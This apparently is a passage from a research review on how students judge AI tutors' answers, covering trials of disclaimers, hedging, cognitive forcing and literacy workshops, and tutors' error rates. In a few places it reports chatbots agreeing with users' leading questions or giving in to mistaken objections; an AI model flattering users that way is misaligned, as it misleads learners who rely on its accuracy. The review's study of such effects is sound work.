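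The patterns were similar whether or not students had already mastered the relevant material, which may mean that knowledge didn't lead them to check more. But students who knew how to write the code may also have sensibly let the chatbot type it for them. Jin and colleagues also counted reading a reply and moving on as passive, so a student who carefully checked an explanation and found it correct would be classified the same way as one who skimmed it. They didn't record whether the chatbot's answers were right.

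Chat logs also show students catching mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' own chat histories, reports that students often noticed wrong or contradictory answers and asked ChatGPT to fix them. ChatGPT typically apologised and tried again. The logs can't show what share of errors students catch, because students don't complain about errors they miss. An apology also doesn't prove that the student was right, since a chatbot may give in to a mistaken objection.

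In the high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues, the plain GPT-4 chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and pupils copied many of its errors onto their practice sheets, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. But most pupils had just asked for the answer, much like those who clicked through to the last hint in older tutors, so their copying is weak evidence of whether explanations persuaded them. The trial also can't separate the harm of learning wrong methods from the harm of missing practice.

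### French pupils and vague answers

In *The Illusion of Understanding* (2025), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues found that younger students had trouble judging a chatbot's answers. They gave 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 an hour to work on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot. Some suggestions were precise and gave the necessary context, while others were vague. Pupils judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own question. They rated each of ChatGPT's answers, then explained the science in their own words.

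Pupils could barely tell good suggestions from poor ones, with an average d' of 0.19. They used 84.9% of the suggestions they judged good, but also 75.9% of those they judged poor. Abdelghani and colleagues take this as a sign that pupils weren't trying to get the best result.

The researchers' other figures suggest a more charitable reading. They sorted ChatGPT's answers into deep ones, which explained how something worked, and shallow ones, which were vague or circular, or gave only an isolated fact.

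| Question the pupil used | Share of answers that were deep |
|---|---|
| Good suggestion | 84.4% |
| Pupil's own question | 38.9% |
| Poor suggestion | 31.1% |

Pupils' own questions worked only slightly better than the poor suggestions. Pupils also judged the suggestions so inaccurately that many they considered poor must have been good. If half of all the suggestions were good, the ones pupils judged poor would have produced deep answers roughly 55% of the time, more often than pupils' own questions did. Using suggestions they thought were poor was therefore a better choice than it looks, even if pupils did it only to save effort.

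Pupils were no better at judging the answers. They rated 71.4% of the shallow answers as useful, compared with 75.9% of the deep ones, and their average d' was 0.07. This result depends partly on the researchers' decision to count the middle rating on a three-point scale as "useful", although its wording described the answer as general or incomplete and not fully helpful. When a pupil accurately gave a vague answer that rating, the researchers counted it as a failure to notice the problem. Even so, pupils gave the lowest rating to shallow answers only slightly more often than to deep ones.

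A vague answer, like the circular explanations in the study by Haber and colleagues, is poor but not necessarily wrong. Abdelghani and colleagues sorted answers by depth, not accuracy, so their study can't show how often pupils would accept wrong advice (F). It may show that pupils stop looking too early, which matters because they can't check an explanation that leaves out the important steps.

Most pupils never asked a follow-up question. The pupils asked 400 questions about 378 problems, and the 22 follow-ups came from only 14 of them. They gave roughly 100 answers the lowest rating, meaning they considered them no use. Even if every follow-up came after one of these answers, pupils did nothing further in the chat about more than three quarters of them. In the end, pupils explained the science correctly in about half of the problems.

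Abdelghani and colleagues also looked for characteristics that went with better judgement.

| Pupils who... | tended to... |
|---|---|
| Had more positive attitudes to AI | Judge both suggestions and answers worse |
| Reported planning and monitoring their own learning more | Judge suggestions better |
| Felt more confident about the topic | Judge answers worse |
| Saw AI as less fair, less useful or harder to use | Ask more follow-up questions |

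Planning and monitoring learning is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The researchers suggest teaching pupils these skills, and others have tested an AI literacy workshop with pupils of similar ages. But the researchers' findings are correlations among 63 pupils, and several are only just statistically significant. They didn't measure language skills, for example, and pupils who struggle with reading might both like chatbots more and judge their answers less well.

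Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the subject did not protect pupils, but they asked pupils how confident they felt instead of testing what they knew, and a confident pupil may hold a misconception. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the study by Helal and colleagues, in which pupils who had solved a mathematics question were good at judging a robot's answer to it.

### Students who bypass a tutor's guidance

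Some AI tutors hold back the answer and guide students with questions and small hints, which teachers call scaffolding. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether students go along with it. They analysed 9,490 chats from nine collections. Four were benchmarks, which developers use to test AI tutors, and five came from chatbots that real students had used.

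A language model scored each student message for "uptake", from −1 (the student sets the direction) to +1 (the tutor does). A message scored high if the student answered the tutor's question or tried its suggested step, and low if the student changed the subject or demanded the answer.

| Source of the chats | Average uptake |
|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Khan Academy mathematics tutor | 0.68 |
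| University English-writing tutor | 0.36 |
| University science and engineering tutor | 0.30 |
| Two university chatbots with no instructions to guide students | −0.02 and −0.07 |

Benchmarks and real use differ partly because language models played many of the students in the benchmarks. One benchmark recorded real pupils working with human tutors, and the pupils' average uptake was 0.76. But they were schoolchildren learning mathematics, while most of the students who used the chatbots were at university, so the kind of tutor may not explain the difference. The Khan Academy chats scored high partly because their publishers had selected examples of effective use.

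Students took up tutors' help somewhat more when the tutors gave more guidance, but the link was weak. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students find it easy to ignore a chatbot because they don't risk seeming rude or foolish. In one chat, the tutor kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

These chats are evidence against the idea that learners simply do as an AI tutor tells them, but they don't show that learners are sceptical of its answers. Uptake measures who steers the conversation, not whether students accept right or wrong advice. A student who ignores three guiding questions and insists on the solution has rejected the tutor's teaching method but may copy the solution without checking it. Another student may answer every question and still notice a mistake in one of them.

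Bypassing a tutor's guidance isn't always bad for learning. Neagu and colleagues point out that a student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what they don't understand. An experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students gives this some support. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who immediately received the right answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints.

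The uptake scores are approximate. Two human raters checked 282 chats and agreed with the language model's scores 78.9% of the time on average, but they agreed only moderately with each other about which scores were right.

### Trials that measure access to a tutor

Trials that compare classes with and without an AI tutor can show whether the tutor improves learning, but usually not how students judge its advice. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent university trial, with 2,379 undergraduates. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a tutor built on GPT-4o to their course websites. Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with access to the tutor.

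The result is weak evidence about reliance because few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of students with access tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor affected only its users, and if use was equally low in the classes behind the main result, users' grades would have had to fall by an implausibly large amount, about 2.5 standard deviations, to produce that average. The tutor's presence might have changed how instructors taught or how other students worked, or the instructors in the two groups might have differed by chance.

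Other studies have linked AI tutors to higher test scores. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts Liu's university trial with another Liu study, in which middle-school pupils who regularly used an AI mathematics tutor scored higher than similar pupils who used it less. Pupils were not randomly assigned in that study, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Test scores could rise because of good explanations, more practice or both, even if students accepted every mistake the tutor made.

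Strong evidence on learning is scarce. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, covers a review by Walker and colleagues, who found only 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 papers. Forty-two of the 52 examined tools for students, mostly at university. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work, but neither use helped consistently. The review grouped studies by effects on academic results and on social and emotional outcomes, and had no category for how well students told right advice from wrong.

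## Trials of warnings, sources, questions and training

Designers can add a warning, links to sources or a question to an AI tutor's answers, and teachers can train learners to check those answers. Almost any of these measures can lower acceptance of wrong advice (F), even if it only makes learners more suspicious of all advice. A measure improves their judgement only if acceptance of right advice (H) falls by less than F or does not fall.

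With an accurate tutor, even a smaller fall in H may cost too much. Suppose a warning lowers F by 10 percentage points and H by 5. Over 1,000 answers from a tutor that is right 90% of the time, learners reject 10 more wrong answers but also 45 more right ones. The warning raises the number of sound decisions only if:

share of advice that is right × fall in H < share of advice that is wrong × fall in F

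In this example, the tutor would have to be right less than two thirds of the time. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful and assumes that a learner who rejects an answer has nowhere else to look.

### Warnings that the tutor can be wrong

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested warnings on 199 students in a databases course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The students could use a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment that earned bonus marks. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to double-check the analysis. The researchers also assigned each student to read the tutor's full instructions, a summary of its goals or an unrelated text beforehand, making six groups in all.

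Students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The question had five options, and more than one could be right. The tutor did badly on it, partly because students asked things like "is option c correct?" and language models tend to agree with the user. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark by revising, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

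| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, out of 1 | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average number of changes to the answer | 1.26 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| Average words per message to the tutor | 22 | 26 | 0.03 |

Students who saw disclaimers lost less (0.05, compared with 0.14), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Making fewer changes should have reduced the loss only to about 0.12, which hints that these students also made better choices about what to change. They also wrote longer messages, which suggests that they put more thought into the conversation.

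The experiment can't show how the disclaimers affected students' use of correct advice, because the researchers compared answers before and after only for this question, on which the tutor was often misleading. Students might have ignored good advice on the other questions too. They were also sceptical from the start, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7, so the result may not apply to more trusting learners.

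Reading the tutor's instructions or goals made no clear difference to students' scores. Students who read the full instructions gained less unwarranted confidence than those who read the unrelated text, and they pasted the question into the chat less often. Reading either the instructions or the goals made students expect more help from the tutor, and their opinion of it fell further after they used it.

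Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested the effect of a disclaimer on both right and wrong advice. They gave 400 US adults two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o with an explanation, and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time.

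One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same disclaimer under every answer, telling them to verify the information. For a third, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth got reasoning that supported an answer without stating it. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The values of d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are approximated from the published rates.

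| | Accepted right advice (H) | Accepted wrong advice (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

With the disclaimer, people accepted less wrong advice and no less right advice. The other two remedies lowered acceptance of both. The evidence for the disclaimer is weak, because the rise in d' is only about one and a half times its standard error.

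The bean-counting task gave no clear evidence that the disclaimer improved judgement. If moving more than halfway towards the tutor's number counts as accepting its advice, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 80% to 74% and of unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. d', which measures how well people told helpful from unhelpful advice, was about 0.56 in both groups, so by this definition the disclaimer only made people more cautious. The researchers also tried stricter and looser definitions, and none showed a clear improvement.

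Both tasks lasted a few minutes. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. A pupil who has read the same warning under hundreds of correct answers has good reason to stop reading it.

School pupils have also been warned about a tutor's mistakes, in a trial where the tutor made none. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The pupils practised solving pairs of linear equations with Maddox, a cartoon fox tutor. At three points, one group read that "Maddox can make mistakes" and was told to think critically about the guidance. The other group was told only to pay careful attention to Maddox's messages. Giving both groups a message was a good choice because it separates the effect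 of mentioning mistakes from the effect of any pop-up.

| Average per problem-solving step | Warned of mistakes | Told to read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Errors | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The pupils warned that hints might be wrong asked for 45% more of them. The groups did not clearly differ in errors or in time per step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted more hints to confirm earlier ones, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. They also acknowledge that more requests can be a sign of misuse. Some pupils may have clicked through to the answer, as in Baker's classrooms, and the averages don't separate these pupils from those who were checking the hints.

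Maddox's hints came from hand-written rules and were all correct, so the trial did not test calibrated reliance. It shows that a single sentence can change how pupils use a tutor, but not whether the sentence would help them notice a mistake. The researchers could not report final test results because many pupils missed the test when classes were cancelled.

### Hedging and shorter answers

In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every response. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that learners need more credible signals of doubt, and help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

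A tutor that hedges on every answer can't show a learner which answers are wrong. Like an apparent flaw in an explanation, a hedge is a reason for doubt only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The next table compares this tutor with an invented one that hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Each tutor gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

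| | Always hedges | Hedges selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 1,000 | 150 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is right | No such answers | 95% |
| Wrong answers found by checking 150 hedged answers | 15 on average | 60 |

With the same amount of checking, the learner finds four times as many errors when the hedging is selective. But most hedged answers are still right, so the learner should check them instead of rejecting them. Selective hedging also makes the 40 wrong answers without a hedge look more reliable.

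Constant hedging can still help. A few hedges may correct a learner's belief that the tutor never errs, bringing their overall trust closer to the tutor's real accuracy. They might also prompt the learner to read the explanation more carefully and find a flaw. That could be how the unvarying disclaimer improved judgement on the LSAT questions, where people could test the argument by reasoning. They had less to check in the bean task because many of the beans were hidden. If so, a constant warning helps only learners who can check the answer, and makes beginners who can't more reluctant to accept advice in general.

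Selective signals work only if they closely match the tutor's errors and learners understand them. The highlighting in the online experiment varied from answer to answer, but it lowered acceptance of right advice almost as much as acceptance of wrong advice. It marked words the model had been unlikely to choose, and a word can be unlikely because the model could easily have phrased the same point differently. Participants knew only that the red and pink words were uncertain. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and gained more confidence after wrong decisions than after right ones.

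*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. Two of them lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, by 0.16 and 0.29 points on a five-point scale. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but none of the displays clearly widened that gap. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing.

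Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting logical errors but didn't consult other resources more often. This fits the idea that learners catch the errors they can easily check. A faulty step is visible in the text and is easier to find when there is less to read. But a wrong fact in an otherwise sound answer usually looks the same as a right one, however short the answer is, so the learner has to look it up.

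A tutor could therefore cut the padding and keep the reasons. Shorter answers might also have made learners more willing to report any answer as wrong, even a correct one, but the improvement was specific to errors of logic, which suggests that they were checking more carefully.

### Making learners think first

Another approach is to interrupt the learner's first reaction, using what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. A tutor could make pupils commit to an answer before showing its own, or ask them why its answer might be wrong.

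Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, made forcing functions well known in research on AI advice. In their experiment, forcing functions reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But people trusted and liked these designs less, and the benefit went mainly to participants with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. This is a problem for schools because the pupils who skip explanations would probably gain least.

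*Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing functions may have made people defer to a machine more. In the online experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, leaving the answer unstated was a kind of forcing function, because people had to work out what the reasoning implied and, for the beans, do the last calculation themselves. If any move towards the tutor's number counts as acceptance, leaving out the answer for the beans lowered acceptance of helpful advice from 91% to 67% and of unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. People's ability to tell the two apart (d') stayed at about 0.3. Those who found the sum too much trouble could ignore the advice whether it was good or bad.

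Those percentages probably understate the effect of thinking first, because everyone in the experiment had to answer alone before seeing any advice. Bo and colleagues note that this is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of adding more forcing to a procedure that already required some thought.

A tutor can also respond to a learner's mistake with questions instead of an explanation. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested this Socratic approach on 400 adults who could not yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation. In one exercise, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, which needs no fence. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

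The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of feedback on three such problems. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a standard explanation with a diagram, and a third saw that explanation plus two or three sentences from a language model about their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with a tutor that withheld the answer and asked questions. When one participant left out a whole side because of the gate, the tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then corrected the equation.

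| | Result |
|---|---|
| Mistakes that learners corrected in the Socratic chat | 131 of 206 (64%) |
| Socratic tutor compared with explanations, on harder versions of the practised problems | 9 percentage points higher |
| Socratic tutor compared with explanations, on other problems | No clear difference |
| Personalised compared with standard explanations | No clear difference |
| Time spent on practice | 13.3 minutes with the Socratic tutor, about 7 minutes with the others |

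The advantage of 9 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, only just reached significance (p = 0.048). It may come partly from the six extra minutes spent with the Socratic tutor, which the other groups could have used for more practice. However, the researchers had predicted that the Socratic tutor would bring no benefit, so they were not looking for a favourable result. Participants also found it less frustrating than the explanations, despite the extra time.

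The results for explanations are more relevant to the persuasion account. The three groups that received some explanation, including the Socratic group, rated their feedback as more effective than participants who saw only the correct equation did. They also felt better prepared for the test, but they did not reliably score higher. The explanations seem to have improved participants' opinion of the teaching more than their ability to do the problems.

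The trial measured learning, not whether learners could spot wrong advice. The researchers gave the tutor the correct equation for every problem, and the only mistakes were the learners' own. Working through each step might help a learner notice when a tutor is wrong. But a tutor that started from the wrong equation could ask the same kind of questions and lead the learner to the wrong answer. The learner might then trust that answer more because they seemed to have worked it out alone. Researchers could test this by giving the Socratic tutor a wrong equation for some problems and counting how many learners object.

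Questions also help only if learners answer them. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, in which pupils engaged with the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. In their own study, the tutor started the conversation after every attempt, so participants did not have to decide to ask for help.

### Teaching pupils to check

Reading a short text about chatbots does not seem to make learners rely less on wrong answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 eight mathematics puzzles with answers and working from GPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 pupils read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general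 introduction.

| | General introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (H) | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted wrong advice (F) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Approximate d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Approximate c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The text fails the test, because acceptance of right advice fell by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant drop, while acceptance of wrong advice fell by 7 points, which could be chance. A general aversion to ChatGPT, caused by the text, remains a good explanation. Puppart and Aru doubt this because aversion should have lowered acceptance of wrong advice too, but that acceptance did fall somewhat, and with so few pupils a real fall could easily miss significance. The halving of d' could also be chance, so the trial does not establish that the text harmed judgement.

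Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.41) but also rejected more right ones (0.35). These correlations don't show that taking longer caused either result, but they are a reason for caution about remedies that only slow pupils down, since slower pupils seem to have been more doubtful of right and wrong answers alike. The researchers cite an earlier study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so the content of a text or the kind of AI may matter.

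Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, using the same kind of science problems as Abdelghani's earlier study of French pupils. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups on other subjects. They predicted whether the chatbot would answer a question well, tried it, judged the reply and improved the question.

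Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The final comparison included 116 pupils aged 13 to 15. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggestion | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used a poor suggestion | 66.7% | 51.5% |
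| Asked a follow-up after using a poor suggestion | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average d' for suggestions | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

Pupils who attended used fewer poor suggestions and only slightly fewer good ones. A successful remedy should produce this pattern, but the evidence that these pupils became better at telling good suggestions from poor ones is weak. The difference in d' could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and so could the difference between the fall in their use of poor suggestions and the fall in their use of good ones.

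The results for the chatbot's answers are more encouraging. After using a suggestion, pupils judged whether the reply was correct. In both groups, these judgements were more accurate after good suggestions, but the difference was larger among pupils who had attended the workshop. Clerc and colleagues take this as a sign that training made pupils' judgements more sensitive to the quality of the question. They did not plant errors or keep the conversations, so the result does not directly measure how pupils responded to right and wrong advice. The comparison also leaves out cases where pupils rejected the suggestion, which trained pupils did more often.

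The clearest change was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled after poor suggestions. Trained pupils who asked more of these follow-ups also gave better final answers. There was no such link among untrained pupils, perhaps because their follow-ups were less useful. Training may also have helped pupils write their own questions. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good suggestion than when they used it, while trained pupils scored no lower.

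The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups were not random. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who came to the workshop but missed the test session, and another 19 who did not finish all six problems. If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out, the workshop would look more effective than it was. All the pupils could use a chatbot during the test, and the gain in score was about one point out of 20, so the trial doesn't show that they learned more science. It also doesn't show how long the new habits lasted.

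### Ranking the remedies

The next table compares the remedies that have figures for both correct and wrong advice on the same scale, ordered by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgement. The last column uses the formula from the start of the section to give the accuracy below which each remedy would increase the number of sound decisions, if the published changes were exact.

| Remedy | Change in acceptance of wrong advice | Change in acceptance of right advice | Helps if advice is right less than |
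|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources, factual questions | −10 points | +6 points | Helps at any accuracy |
| Disclaimer, LSAT questions | −12 points | +5 points | Helps at any accuracy |
| Disclaimer, counting beans | −8 points | −6 points | 57% of the time |
| Workshop, suggested questions | −15 points | −5 points | 76% of the time |
| Answer left unstated, LSAT questions | −19 points | −8 points | 70% of the time |
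| Uncertain words highlighted, LSAT questions | −18 points | −14 points | 56% of the time |
| Short text about ChatGPT | −7 points | −18 points | 29% of the time |

Sources rank first because the rise in d' in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was about three times its standard error, though the participants were all adults answering factual questions. Disclaimers are a distant second. They improved judgement on one of two tasks, and the university classroom experiment also suggests a benefit, but it did not test right advice. Disclaimers are also very easy to add.

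The workshop has the best evidence for school-age pupils, but it ranks third because the classes were not randomly assigned and the figures are for suggested questions, not the chatbot's answers. Its 76% threshold also matters less than it seems, because a pupil who rejects a suggested question can write a better one, while the formula assumes that rejected advice brings no benefit.

Shorter answers would come next. Li and colleagues measured error detection directly, which is better evidence than a fall in acceptance, but they found an improvement only for errors of logic. Cognitive forcing follows, since it reliably makes people accept less wrong advice but often makes them accept less right advice too. Highlighting unlikely words and constant hedging rank lower still. The highlighting barely changed d', and constant hedging can't help learners tell right answers from wrong ones unless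 it prompts them to check. The short text comes last because its only clear effect was to make people accept less right advice.

The Socratic tutor and the warning about Maddox cannot be placed in this order because neither was tested with wrong advice. The warning changed how often pupils asked the tutor for help, but that help was always correct.

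## What the evidence implies for giving tutors to young or novice learners

The more often a tutor is wrong, the more it matters whether learners can spot its mistakes. Published error rates for language-model tutors range from about one message in 700 to one in six, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted as an error.

### How often tutors make mistakes

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching. Qualified teachers read everything LearnLM drafted and could edit it before the pupil saw it.

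The teachers found factual errors in five of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. That is 0.14%, or about one in 720, which the paper rounds to 0.1%. The errors were fairly mild, and none taught a false method. In two of them, LearnLM misreported the answer a pupil had chosen, and in another it put a word in Chinese characters into an English sentence.

The true rate may have been higher, because the teachers looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed and would have missed any they had approved without noticing. They made about a third of their changes to improve "factual or contextual clarity". If every draft changed for that reason had counted as faulty, the rate would have been 8.6%.

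*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) used a broader definition of error, which included feedback that might mislead or confuse a beginner. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam and received feedback from GPT-4. Although GPT-4 had the correct solutions, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (6.99%) contained an error. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed help, contained an error, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on right answers.

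Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models. In one, *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), 117 adults solved calculus problems with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Raters checked 146 of its messages that contained mathematics. Each rater judged about 97% of them correct and found wrong mathematics in at most two. The sample is too small to tell whether the true rate of wrong mathematics is nearer one in a thousand or one in fifty messages.

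The spoken Gemini tutor that Jacobs and colleagues tested with children learning Scratch did much worse. It overlooked many of the children's errors and made a central factual error in 17.0% of its responses. For example, it told a child to look for the "repeat" block among the blue blocks, but that block is orange.

| Tutor and task | Information about the answer | Responses with errors |
|---|---|---|
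| LearnLM, school mathematics | Correct answer and the pupil's likely misconception | 5 of 3,617 (0.14%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, calculus | Reference solution | 0 to 2 of 146 (up to 1.4%) |
| GPT-4, statistics exam | Correct solution | 167 of 2,389 (7.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, spoken help with Scratch | Task description only | 199 of 1,170 (17.0%) |

These rates show that a newer model doesn't guarantee a more accurate tutor, though they can't be used to rank the models because the tasks and definitions differ. The Gemini model was released well after GPT-4, but it had no solution to refer to and had to interpret a child's speech and a shared screen.

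### The case for following a tutor that is nearly always right

Children accept most of what teachers and textbooks tell them, because they know too little to check it. They would learn very little if they didn't accept it. Teachers make mistakes too, although the Eedi trial did not measure how often its human tutors made them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by a human tutor and five by an AI tutor, which is too few for a firm comparison.

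Learners also miss out when they refuse a good tutor's help. In the Eedi trial, pupils who chatted with LearnLM under supervision answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for pupils who got only a pre-written hint.

The novice in the earlier Bayesian example saw a flaw in 30% of wrong explanations and mistakenly saw one in 5% of right ones. If the tutor makes one error in a thousand messages, the odds that a message is right start at 999 to 1. Seeing a flaw divides them by six:

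999 × (0.05 ÷ 0.30) = 166.5

At odds of 166.5 to 1, the tutor is still right 99.4% of the time when the novice sees a flaw. Even the expert in that example, who saw flaws in 80% of wrong explanations and 2% of right ones, should usually accept this tutor's answer despite seeing a flaw. The next table shows the same calculation for the error rates in the statistics and Scratch studies.

| Share of messages that are wrong | Chance the message is right if a novice sees a flaw | Chance the message is right if an expert sees a flaw | Apparent flaws a novice must check to find one error |
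|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 168 |
| 7% | 69% | 25% | 3.2 |
| 17% | 45% | 11% | 1.8 |

With the most accurate tutor, a novice who rejects every message that seems flawed makes the right decision on 94.9% of messages, while one who accepts everything does so on 99.9%. Checking each message that seems flawed is hardly worthwhile either, since only one check in 168 would find an error. This tutor is also far above the 44% accuracy at which explanations began to improve medical students' decisions on average. If its fluent explanations make pupils more willing to accept its advice, most of the additional statements they accept will be true.

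With the Scratch tutor, the same novice should reject a message that seems flawed. Following the tutor's advice is therefore sensible with some tutors and unwise with others, and a child can't easily tell which kind they have. Only seven of the 23 children who used the Scratch tutor said they had noticed it talking nonsense or making mistakes.

### Why a low average error rate may not be enough

Errors tend to cluster, so a tutor's average accuracy can hide topics on which it is unreliable. In the statistics exam, GPT-4 gave error-free feedback on 13 of the 38 tasks, while two tasks accounted for at least 64 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback. On one of those two, nearly half of the feedback was wrong. If our novice had seen a flaw in a piece of feedback on that task, the feedback would have had only about a 15% chance of being right. The Scratch tutor was also uneven, giving fully correct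 responses 46% of the time to one child and 94% of the time to another.

Even a tutor that makes one error in a thousand messages could have such weak spots. If all its errors fell within 1% of its messages, one in ten of those messages would be wrong. If a novice saw a flaw in one of them, that message would have a 60% chance of being right, compared with 99.4% if the errors were spread evenly across all messages.

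One flaw can also mislead many pupils. The worst task in the statistics exam gave students a new table of data, but GPT-4 kept referring to an earlier one and gave 34 students wrong information. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a blog post about the Eedi trial, suggests that a pupil might receive about 50 messages in a lesson. That is realistic for a talkative tutor, because the children learning Scratch received an average of 51 task-related responses each. For a class of 30 and a tutor with one error in a thousand messages:

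50 × 30 × 0.001 = 1.5 errors per class lesson

If the AI tutors' errors are unrelated, one or two pupils in a class will typically see an error in each lesson. If the errors come from a shared flaw, nine lessons in ten might have none, while in the tenth half the class learns the same false rule. The average is the same, but a shared flaw could leave many pupils with a misconception that the teacher didn't cause and may not know about.

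Many pupils will receive far fewer than 50 messages. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). Pupils who use a tutor less also see fewer of its errors.

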